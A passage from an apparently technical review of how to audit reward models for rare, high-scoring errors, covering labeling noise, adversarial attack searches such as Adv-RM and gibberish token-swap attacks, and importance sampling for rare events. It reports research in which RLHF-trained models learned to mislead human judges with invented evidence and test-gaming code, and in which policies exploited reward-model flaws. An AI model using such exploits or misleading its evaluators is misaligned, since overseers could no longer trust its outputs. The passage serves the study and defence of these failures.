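Gui and colleagues also tested whether the tail excess could predict where a cap would help. Each of the 65 combinations gave two tests, one for each held-out half, and a cap clearly helped in nine of the 130. The tail excess from the calibration half had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.983, meaning that 98.3% of the time it ranked a randomly chosen test from those nine as riskier than one from the other 121. Rank accuracy, which measures how often the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one, had an AUC of 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.003 to 0.042, so it isn't clear that the tail excess predicts better.

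In the six failing combinations, rank accuracy was between 39% and 54%, close to chance or worse. Those reward models ranked programs badly across the whole range, so an average would almost certainly show the failure. This is evidence against any strong claim that averages are useless.

The data had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to test the narrower claim that averages miss small defects in otherwise good reward models. Gui and colleagues produced such a case in simulation by giving worse responses noisier scores. Rank accuracy was 83%, yet true quality peaked at n = 32 and had fallen 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

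They also tested real reward models further into the tail, using 256 responses to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. Four reward models that saw both question and answer had rank accuracies from 71% to 81%, and none showed a clear decline in correctness up to n = 256. Correctness clearly declined only when a reward model saw only the answers, peaking at n = 4 and falling six points by n = 256. Rank accuracy in that case was 58%, so it again correctly indicated the decline.

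Rank accuracy therefore seems a sensible first screen, and a poor result is reason enough to reject a reward model. Labels at the top of the range then show how large n can be. There is little evidence so far on how often a reward model passes the screen but still has a narrow defect.

### Which measurements predict the result of training

Auditing is easy with best-of-n because the same pool of responses can be used for every n. Testing a measurement against the results of training takes much more compute, because each data point requires training a model.

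Zhang and colleagues had calculated that the outcome of optimization depends on accuracy among the best responses, and they tested this with training experiments. Their reward came from a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a response's score was the weighted share it met. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and later judged the trained models, so it served as the true reward.

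The most informative comparison changed only the examples used to improve the rubric. One version added criteria that separated two responses from a strong model, and the other used two responses from a weaker model. The strong-pair rubric matched GPT-4.1's judgments more often on high-quality responses (45.8% against 42.2%) but less often on low-quality ones (66.7% against 67.9%). Ties counted as wrong, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Models trained with the strong-pair rubric won more often on all four sets of test prompts, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Accuracy on good responses seems to have mattered more, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small and no human judged the results.

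Longer training runs are consistent with this explanation. Policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair of responses, improved early and then declined quickly. When the rubrics were refined with several varied pairs of strong responses, the decline came much later.

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by having people judge language models trained with them. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model to select preferred and rejected responses from these. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's selections with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new responses during training. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes. Five of the trained models beat the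 original, and the other four came out slightly below it, within the margin of error.

The overall measure that best predicted the votes was simply how often a reward model picked the response that a person had preferred. How well a reward model ranked whole language models had almost no correlation with the votes. This fits the earlier point about averages over prompts, because a reward model can rank whole models correctly without being good at choosing between two responses to one prompt. Among these reward models, scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

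Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. But with nine data points, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and this was one of many measures they tried. InternLM2-7B also fits the pattern badly. It lost 17 points on programming in the tail-excess audit, yet produced the third-best model in the vote. A reward model with a bad tail on one task can evidently still work well for training on a different mix of prompts.

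DPO also tests the upper tail of the score distribution only mildly. The preferred response in each pair was the highest-scoring of 16, so a defect in the top 0.1% of scores would have affected under 2% of the training pairs.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models and recorded the best checkpoint for each. Benchmark scores predicted the PPO results only weakly. A policy that improved and then collapsed would appear in those results at its peak, so they don't show how far the policies would fall if training continued.

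### Labeling errors

Everything so far assumes correct labels. This assumption is least safe when errors are rare, because even careful labelers then flag more false errors than real ones.

Suppose labelers catch 90% of tail errors and wrongly flag 1% of good responses, and the true error frequency is 0.1%. Among 100,000 responses, the labelers catch 90 of the 100 errors and also flag about 1,000 of the 99,900 good responses. About 92% of the flags are therefore false, and the apparent error frequency is 1.1%, about eleven times the true frequency.

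Labelers' false flags affect an audit much more than the errors they miss. If labelers miss 10% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 clean labels rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. But if they wrongly flag 1% of good responses, 3,000 good responses produce about 30 flags, so the audit almost never comes back clean, and the auditor has to recheck every flag.

An auditor who knows both rates can correct the estimate with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyze it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

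error frequency = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

With the numbers above, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the auditor believes the false-flag rate is 0.9%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%, and if they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take trusted labels on about 150,000 good responses.

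Stratifying by score also helps reduce the share of flags that are false. If all 100 errors are in the top 1% of scores, they make up a tenth of the 1,000 responses in that band. Labeling those responses yields 90 true flags and nine false ones, so 9% of the flags are false.

A 1% false-flag rate may be optimistic when quality is a matter of opinion. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined a reward model trained on a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons. After training, the model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of them. When GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same pairs, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of those the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. Many of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be doubtful human labels. The two models could also share a bias that people lack,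 so their agreement against a human label is a reason to recheck it but not enough to overrule it.

### When optimization misleads the labelers

This section has so far treated labelers' mistakes as unrelated to optimization. But a reward model learns from human judgments, including the mistaken ones, so a policy trained to score well may learn to produce the errors that people miss.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For reliable answers, the study used several readers without time limits for the passages and an average of 34 unit tests for each program.

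Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three setups, with almost no gain in correctness. Training with a reward model made specifically for the passage questions raised the share of wrong answers that judges approved from 41% to 65%. This comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

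An audit's catch rate therefore changes with the policy. In the passage task, it fell from 59% on the reference policy to 35% on the optimized one. An auditor who used the 59% rate and found no errors in 300 optimized outputs would report a bound of 1.7%, when the correct bound was 2.9%.

The experiment is fairly old, and its judges were weak. Even before training, they gave wrong verdicts on over 40% of the passage questions, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. Careful labelers with more time would presumably do better. Still, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models trained to argue for conviction in cases from historical London trials. The models were rewarded only for how far they moved a receiver's stated belief, and training greatly increased their use of false information, misrepresentation and pressure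 on the receiver. The receiver appears to have been another language model, so this is better evidence about automated judges than about people.

The optimized policy's outputs are the most relevant responses to label and may be the hardest to label well. An auditor who can't label every response carefully should therefore take more care with these outputs than with ordinary responses.

### Getting better labels

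Having a second person label every flagged response takes little extra work because few responses are flagged. In the example with 100,000 responses, a second labeler with the same error rates would confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and only ten of the 999 false ones, cutting the false share from 92% to 11%. This assumes that the two labelers err independently. If some responses look bad to everyone, and the second labeler repeats half of the false flags, 86% of the confirmed flags are still false. Rechecking flags also doesn't find errors that the first labeler missed.

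Experts and longer time limits help catch the missed errors. An exact checker can replace human judgment entirely, as in the programming and mathematics tasks of PPE, but most of what people want from a language model has no such checker. A checker can also miss errors that its tests do not cover. Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy during training for writing programs that passed the two simplest unit tests for each problem, to imitate what hurried people check. The policy learned to pass those tests but did not become more likely to pass the full set.

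Machine labels are cheap enough to cover millions of responses, and a small human sample can correct them. In prediction-powered inference, an LLM judge labels a large sample, and people also label a small random subset. The estimate is

judge's flag rate on the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) on the subset,

where a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. The second term removes the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Chen and colleagues prove that it has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate separately.

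For rare errors, basic prediction-powered inference can be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of errors and falsely flags 1% of good responses, the true error frequency is 0.1%, and people label 3,000 responses. The human labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.18 points by the variance formula of Chen and colleagues, even with unlimited labels from the judge. Its standard error is larger because the judge's false flags outnumber the true errors ten to one, and the correction for them has to be estimated from the 3,000 human labels.

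A refined version, PPI++, avoids the loss by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to minimize the variance. But when 0.1% of responses are errors, it reduces the variance by only 7%, equivalent to 8% more human labels. When the same judge is applied to a band where 10% of responses are errors, the variance falls by 80%, equivalent to five times as many human labels. Machine labels are therefore most useful after stratification has concentrated the errors.

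Both versions treat the human label as the truth. If people approve 65% of the wrong answers in the subset, the correction moves the estimate towards their labels, even where the judge was right.

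## Adversarial search for responses that score too high

If one response in a million is a tail error, an auditor must label about three million random responses to have a 95% chance of finding one. In adversarial search, the auditor tries to find such errors with far fewer labels by building an attacker, often a language model trained with reinforcement learning, that looks for responses with a high score and a low true reward.

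Finding responses with high scores is easy because a computer can query the reward model millions of times, but recognizing which of them have low true reward is harder. *RubricArmor* (2026) counts an attack on a scoring rubric only if the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which trains a "hacker" policy against a network designed to detect it, warns that many of the hacker's high-scoring responses are good. People can't label every candidate during a search, so each design needs a faster substitute for true reward, and that substitute limits which errors the search can find.

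### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as the substitute. Their method, Adv-RM, rescales both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then trains the attacker to maximize

R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one. The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting language model's ordinary responses to that prompt. If a response scores below the threshold, its reward is R₁ minus a penalty large enough that clearing the threshold always gives a higher reward.

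The weight λ was between 8 and 12. It has to be large so that the attacker earns little for responses that both models rate as good. If the target and the second model score one response +3 and +1, and another +1 and −1, both responses earn 2 with λ at 1. With λ at 10, the first earns −7 and the second earns 11, so the attacker learns to write responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible. A final filter keeps a response only if it clears the threshold and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

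Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The target and the second model were both 8-billion-parameter networks trained on the gold model's labels, with different random seeds. An attack succeeded if the target scored one response higher and the gold model scored the other higher. Because this can happen by chance when two responses are nearly equal, a stricter standard required the target to score the response above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met the stricter standard on all 128 test prompts, using the best of four attacks on each. Policies trained for too long against the target met it 1.3% of the time. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never met it.

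Every part of the design raised the strict success rate on the training prompts, which was 93% with the full method, 73% without the filter and 16% with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold it was zero, presumably because the attacker then wrote responses that both models scored low.

The main test used three leading reward models of the time. Four people judged about 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced which response. A pair counted as a success if they preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower.

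| Reward model | Flaw that Adv-RM found | Adv-RM | Overoptimized policy | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

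With so few pairs, the 79% has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 88%, but the gap between Adv-RM and the other methods is far too large to be due to chance. Automated judges were less dependable than people. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%, so an auditor who relied on that judge alone would have dismissed most of the errors.

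Bukharin and colleagues found that each reward model had a different flaw and that attacks on one seldom worked on another. They saw weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, even though the same company developed both. Each reward model therefore needs its own search.

### What a found error proves

If a search finds a response that the reward model overrates by 5, the model's largest error has a magnitude of at least 5. This lower bound holds however contrived the response is and however the attacker found it.

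Adversarial search provides almost no information about how often a reward model errs. The error frequency under the reference policy is at least the probability of the response that the search found, but that probability is usually negligible for all but the shortest responses. Adv-RM's 100% success rate doesn't measure this frequency either, because it describes the output of an attacker trained to produce errors. To estimate the frequency from a search, an auditor would have to know how much more likely the search made each response and correct for that, as importance sampling does.

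Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show how weakly the size of a reward model's errors can be related to their frequency. In their attack, a language model writes a response, and a fixed table then swaps each token for another, which turns the text into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and reinforcement learning trains the language model on that score. The attack needs no second reward model, because any nonsense that scores well is an error.

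Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. After training, all 800 nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. Read as log-odds, that difference implies odds of over 200 billion to one that a labeler would prefer the nonsense. Yet when Zhang and colleagues scored random strings of tokens, the average was −3.4 and none outscored GPT-5's answers. An auditor who tested the model on random gibberish would have concluded that it handles gibberish well, and would have been right about how often it errs.

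Some of these errors also depend on length. In a second version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, but at 2,048 tokens the average was above 30. An audit that capped responses at 1,500 tokens would have missed the problem.

### Starting from responses of known quality

An attacker can also start from responses that are already known to be good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a language model on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what people reject. At each step this model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

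score of the response so far + α × log(probability of the token).

The second term keeps the text readable. In one example, a misspelled answer to a question about stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the response labelers preferred scored 3.4. The same method can also find good responses that the reward model underrates, by using a normally trained model and choosing tokens that lower the score.

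REFORM was clearly better than simpler methods, such as random edits, at finding underrated good responses. For overrated bad responses, the kind an optimizer exploits, the simpler methods did about as well as REFORM. Letting the search choose from ten or more tokens instead of five uncovered more of these errors but made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five. They don't claim to find every failure and note that generating all of them may be infeasible.

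Rewriting a labeled pair of responses is simpler still, because the original label carries over. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to pairs from the first RewardBench. Some, such as paraphrasing, preserve meaning, while others, such as adding typos, damage both responses equally and should leave their order unchanged. The benchmark's mathematics problems contained an accidental clue, because correct responses always put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven conventional reward models tested, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. None of the transformations is tailored to a particular reward model, and Wu and colleagues expect that tailored ones would hurt performance more.

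Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turn this kind of test into a formal statistical test. For each pair, they compute the reward model's confidence in the better response, σ(r(A) − r(B)), before and after a perturbation. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the sign of each pair's drop and recompute the test statistic, B times. If c of the B recomputed statistics are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Because they run ten tests on each reward model, they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures they report.

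Zang and colleagues counted 21 of 26 reward models as failing on conversational prompts. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses did the most harm. They also trained policies with ten of the reward models and found a rank correlation of −0.88 between measured risk and the policies' later performance. That figure probably overstates how well the audit predicts ordinary training, because they deliberately chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and measured how well each policy held up when its training included the same kinds of perturbation.

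Both methods yield frequencies, but for an artificial distribution of rewritten text. They can also miss rare failures because they average over inputs. Suppose a perturbation eliminates the reward model's confidence in one pair out of 1,000 and leaves the other 999 unchanged. The effect size is 0.03 and the p-value is about 0.5, so Reward Auditor would not detect the failure.

### Scoring every possible response

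In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" instead of sampling answers. Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

An auditor with a complete list can calculate the exact share of answers that score above any threshold. Weighting each token by a language model's probability of writing it gives the exact frequency of high scores under that model. No other search described here can do this, even for a small set of responses.

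Turning a frequency of high scores into an error frequency still requires the true reward of each answer. As the closest available substitute, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where people had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they rank higher. They had the reward models score about 7,500 items from the site. People ranked the universe first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) was 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between pairs of models. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since the site's users are not a representative group and saw a different question, with pictures.

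Scoring every possible response is impractical beyond one token. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 16 billion two-token responses, which would take about six months to score at 1,000 per second. Three-token responses would take about 66,000 years. The highest one-token score also doesn't show how high longer responses can score. For one reward model with 2 billion parameters, the best single token scored about 4.6. Christian and colleagues then used a gradient-based search, which uses the network's derivatives to choose token swaps likely to raise the score, and found a string of only a few tokens that scored 9.4 on the same question.

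### When a search finds nothing

After attacking a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues tried to repair it by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, the rejected response came from an attacker and the preferred one was an ordinary response with an above-average score. The researchers didn't check these labels by hand, because the attacks succeeded so often. They trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset, attacked it and repeated the process. The attacks stopped working after two rounds.

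This shows that one attacker, with one objective and one starting language model, could no longer find errors. Even if all its attacks on 128 fresh prompts had failed, the rule of three would bound only that attacker's success rate, at about 2.3%. That bound would not apply to responses that the attacker doesn't write.

Adv-RM's objective also steers the attacker away from errors that both reward models share. If both models score a terrible response at +3 and λ is 10, the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss responses that all its reward models wrongly rate highly. Retraining on the responses it finds removes errors that the two models disagree about but may leave the shared ones in place, so the attacks would stop working whether or not any shared errors remained.

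The search misses other errors because the attacker rarely or never writes the responses that trigger them. Adv-RM's attacker starts as an ordinary language model and mostly writes recognizable text with something wrong in it. Zhang and colleagues had to add a token-swapping step to get their attacker to explore pure nonsense. Two rounds of failed Adv-RM attacks would be weak evidence about how a reward model scores such nonsense.

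Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, describe a case where a search failed and an optimizer then succeeded. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Their search used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44, and they concluded that this model resisted the attack entirely.

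They then trained a policy with reinforcement learning against the same Qwen model, and the policy found an exploit anyway. It learned to avoid mistakes by writing very short responses with little substance. The token search could hardly have found this exploit, because it only added text to flawed solutions. The flawed steps remained, and each solution's overall score was that of its worst step.

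Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched more widely by dividing possible attacks into 25 cells by type and size and keeping the most damaging one found in each. On the same Qwen model, they found 44 successful attacks when the overall score was the average of the step scores, but only one when it was the minimum. Most of the vulnerability came from how the step scores were combined, so the results of an audit using one rule wouldn't have applied to the other.

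Shihab and Afrin prove that covering most of the cells doesn't bound the worst remaining error. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. After they had repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining error was 62% of the original maximum, and with one cell left unrepaired it was 15%.

A bound on the worst case requires an assumption about how fast errors can change. Suppose the error can change by at most L per unit of distance between responses, every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested error exceeds ε. Then no possible attack produces an error above ε + Lr. But nobody has a usable value of L or r for free-form text, and a grid of attack types doesn't provide one.

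### Whether an optimizer would find the same errors

An auditor might reply that a search only needs to cover responses that an optimizer could reach. Adv-RM looks promising for such a search. Its attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Bukharin and colleagues later used for ordinary policy training.

Unlike the dedicated attacker, an ordinary optimizer has no second reward model pushing it towards bad responses, so it can raise its score in any way, including by writing well. The overoptimized policies in the comparison were trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, yet people confirmed clear errors in only 18% to 24% of their pairs, compared with 79% to 100% for the dedicated attacker. Bukharin and colleagues note that many of the overoptimized responses were good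 apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

Adv-RM's success rate therefore greatly overstates how often ordinary training of that length produces clear errors. Stronger optimization might narrow the gap. The Qwen result shows that a search can also understate the danger, so a search gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the errors of an optimized policy. A failed search would be stronger evidence if the attacker started from the same model as the optimizer and had a weaker penalty for moving away from it, more training steps and a trustworthy measure of true reward. Even then, it would suggest but not guarantee that similar training runs avoid clear errors.

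A more direct test is whether repairing the errors that a search finds improves later training, and the evidence is encouraging. Policies trained with Adv-RM's repaired reward models stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with conventional reward models. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best true reward increased only slightly, and the main benefit was that true reward began to decline later. Average accuracy would have given little reason to prefer the repaired model, since it rose only from 83.3% to 84.0% on the first RewardBench.

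Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

REFORM, another repair, enlarged the training data by 10%. It made reward models more resistant on average to four kinds of edits but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Wu and colleagues also made a reward model more robust by training it to give paraphrases similar scores. On conversational prompts, this reduced the accuracy lost to rewriting from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and it helped with kinds of rewriting that the training had not included. Language models that used this reward model for selection or training won up to 59% of comparisons against those that used a standard one, according to an automated judge.

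Searches therefore seem to find some, but not all, of the flaws that optimizers exploit. By the end of the second round, Adv-RM's attacker could no longer find responses that the reward model scored too high. But policies trained with such models still improved for only a limited number of steps, which suggests that some exploitable errors remained.

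## Importance sampling and other rare-event estimators

A search for tail errors shows that they exist but not how often the reference policy's responses cause them. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency. The auditor draws responses from a different distribution, called the proposal, which produces errors far more often. The auditor then weights each error by the response's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the proposal.

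### Weighting each draw

Let π(y) be the probability of response y under the reference policy and g(y) its probability under the proposal. The error frequency is the sum of π(y) over all errors. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(y) changes nothing:

error frequency = Σ π(y) = Σ g(y) × π(y)/g(y), summed over all errors y.

The right-hand side is an average under the proposal, so an auditor can estimate it from m responses y₁, …, yₘ drawn from the proposal:

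estimate = (1/m) × Σ w(yᵢ) e(yᵢ).

The error indicator e(y) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(y) = π(y)/g(y) is the likelihood ratio. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal g that gives every error nonzero probability.

If one response in a million is an error, plain sampling needs about 10^8 draws, containing about 100 errors, to estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling needs only 900 draws for the same precision if its proposal distribution produces an error one time in ten and keeps the errors' relative probabilities unchanged. This proposal makes every error 100,000 times as likely, so each error gets a weight of 0.00001. The 900 draws contain about 90 errors, with a standard deviation of 9.

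A proposal can also fail without any sign. Suppose it makes only half of the errors more likely, perhaps those written in English, and never produces the others. It still yields an error one time in ten, but each now has a weight of 0.000005. After 900 draws the auditor reports a frequency of 0.5 in a million with an apparent standard error of 10%, although the true frequency is one in a million, ten standard errors higher.

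Giving a tiny probability to the half of the errors that the proposal misses makes the estimate right on average but hardly helps in practice. If the proposal produces one of those errors once in a million draws, each one drawn has a weight of 0.5. About one audit in 1,100 draws such an error, and its estimate jumps to about 560 in a million. Nearly all the other audits report about half the true frequency.

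Importance sampling is better at showing that errors are common than at showing that they are rare. The estimate is never negative, and its average never exceeds the true frequency. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 20 times the true frequency at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a 95% confidence lower bound for any proposal distribution. No upper bound works for every proposal.

An estimate of zero is especially easy to misread. If the proposal hits the event with probability h, all m draws miss it with probability (1 − h)^m, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. By the rule of three, 3,000 draws with no errors give an upper bound of 0.1% on h. To bound the error rate under the reference policy, the auditor also needs an upper limit on the weights. Beh and colleagues also prove that plain sampling can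 succeed where importance sampling fails when the proposal hits the event much less often than the original distribution does.

### Why the number of draws grows exponentially

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in many settings, importance sampling needs about e^D draws, where D is the KL divergence between the distribution of interest and the proposal. For a rare event, the distribution of interest is the reference policy conditioned on that event.

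Each response drawn from the restricted distribution is more or less likely there than under the proposal, and the KL divergence D is the average logarithm of that probability ratio. A typical error is therefore about e^D times less likely under the proposal than under the restricted distribution, and the auditor needs about e^D draws before such errors appear in their proper proportion. With far fewer draws, the sample usually misses them and the estimate comes out too low.

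This agrees with the example. Plain sampling of a one-in-a-million event has D = log 1,000,000, so e^D is a million. The proposal that hits the event evenly one time in ten has D = log 10, so e^D is 10. In both cases, reducing the relative error to 10% takes roughly 100 times e^D samples.

Small differences add up over a long response. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of using sequences of 500 fair-coin tosses to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per toss, but it comes to 10 nats per sequence, so the estimate needs about 24,000 sequences. The logarithm of the weight also varies by about 4.4 between sequences, so a reliable estimate could take a hundred times more. Beh and colleagues show exactly when the estimate becomes accurate, which is once the number of draws is large compared with the weights of typical members of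 the event, relative to the event's probability.

The textbook way to choose a sample size uses the variance of the weights. For the coins, it gives about 330 million sequences, because a few astronomically large weights dominate the variance. Estimating the variance from the draws themselves tends to give too small a sample size, since the largest weights are the ones most likely to be missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using this estimate to decide when an importance sampling estimate has settled. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes checking how far the observed weights are from equal, measured by KL divergence. This check also depends only on the observed draws, so it can fail to detect that a proposal misses half of the errors, because the errors that do appear can all have the same weight.

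### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several such estimators on transformer language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words.

The event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through each model to measure the true probabilities. They selected tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each method a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million event even once.

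They tested two importance samplers. One adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to measure how much each possible token raises the model's score for the target token, makes the helpful tokens more common, and updates these measurements after every batch. The other looks at the whole input, with a proposal proportional to

original probability × e^(score of the target token / T),

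where T controls how strongly the proposal favors high scores. This is the same formula as the optimum of KL-penalized training, with T in place of β. Nobody can sample from it directly, so a random walk changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit inputs in the right proportions. The walk can exploit combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match.

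Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any instance of the event. For each random input, the simpler version records the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero.

The more elaborate version splits each of 65,536 activations (the lists of numbers inside the network just before its output) into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then pairs every part along that direction with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and calculates what share of them would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it works best when both contribute about equally to the event.

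The measure of accuracy was the loss t − log t − 1, where t is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows average losses, and lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
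| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would almost always return zero. Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version did better in larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is as bad as every estimate being 3.8 times too low.

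This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. The adjustment helped the methods, but it wouldn't be available in a real audit, where the true probabilities are unknown.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" supports further work on activation extrapolation because importance sampling can't estimate the probability of an event it never finds. The paper's example is SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, so an importance sampler would report zero. But treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2^−256. A reward model could likewise have errors that no search finds but whose frequency someone could estimate from the network's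 structure. Such an estimate depends entirely on its assumption. The recombination method assumed that its two parts were independent, and because they weren't really, it stopped improving when given many more samples and was then still less accurate than importance sampling.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without adjusting the outputs. For the rarest tokens, both importance samplers often found no instances and returned an estimate of zero.

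Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It works on activations instead of text:

1. Run 65,536 random inputs through the model, record the activations and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
2. Take 2,000 activations and calculate how far the target token's score is above or below its best rival's. The event occurs when this margin reaches zero.
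3. Set a threshold at the 60th percentile of the margins, record the share at or above it (about 40%), and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold. This spreads the copies out.
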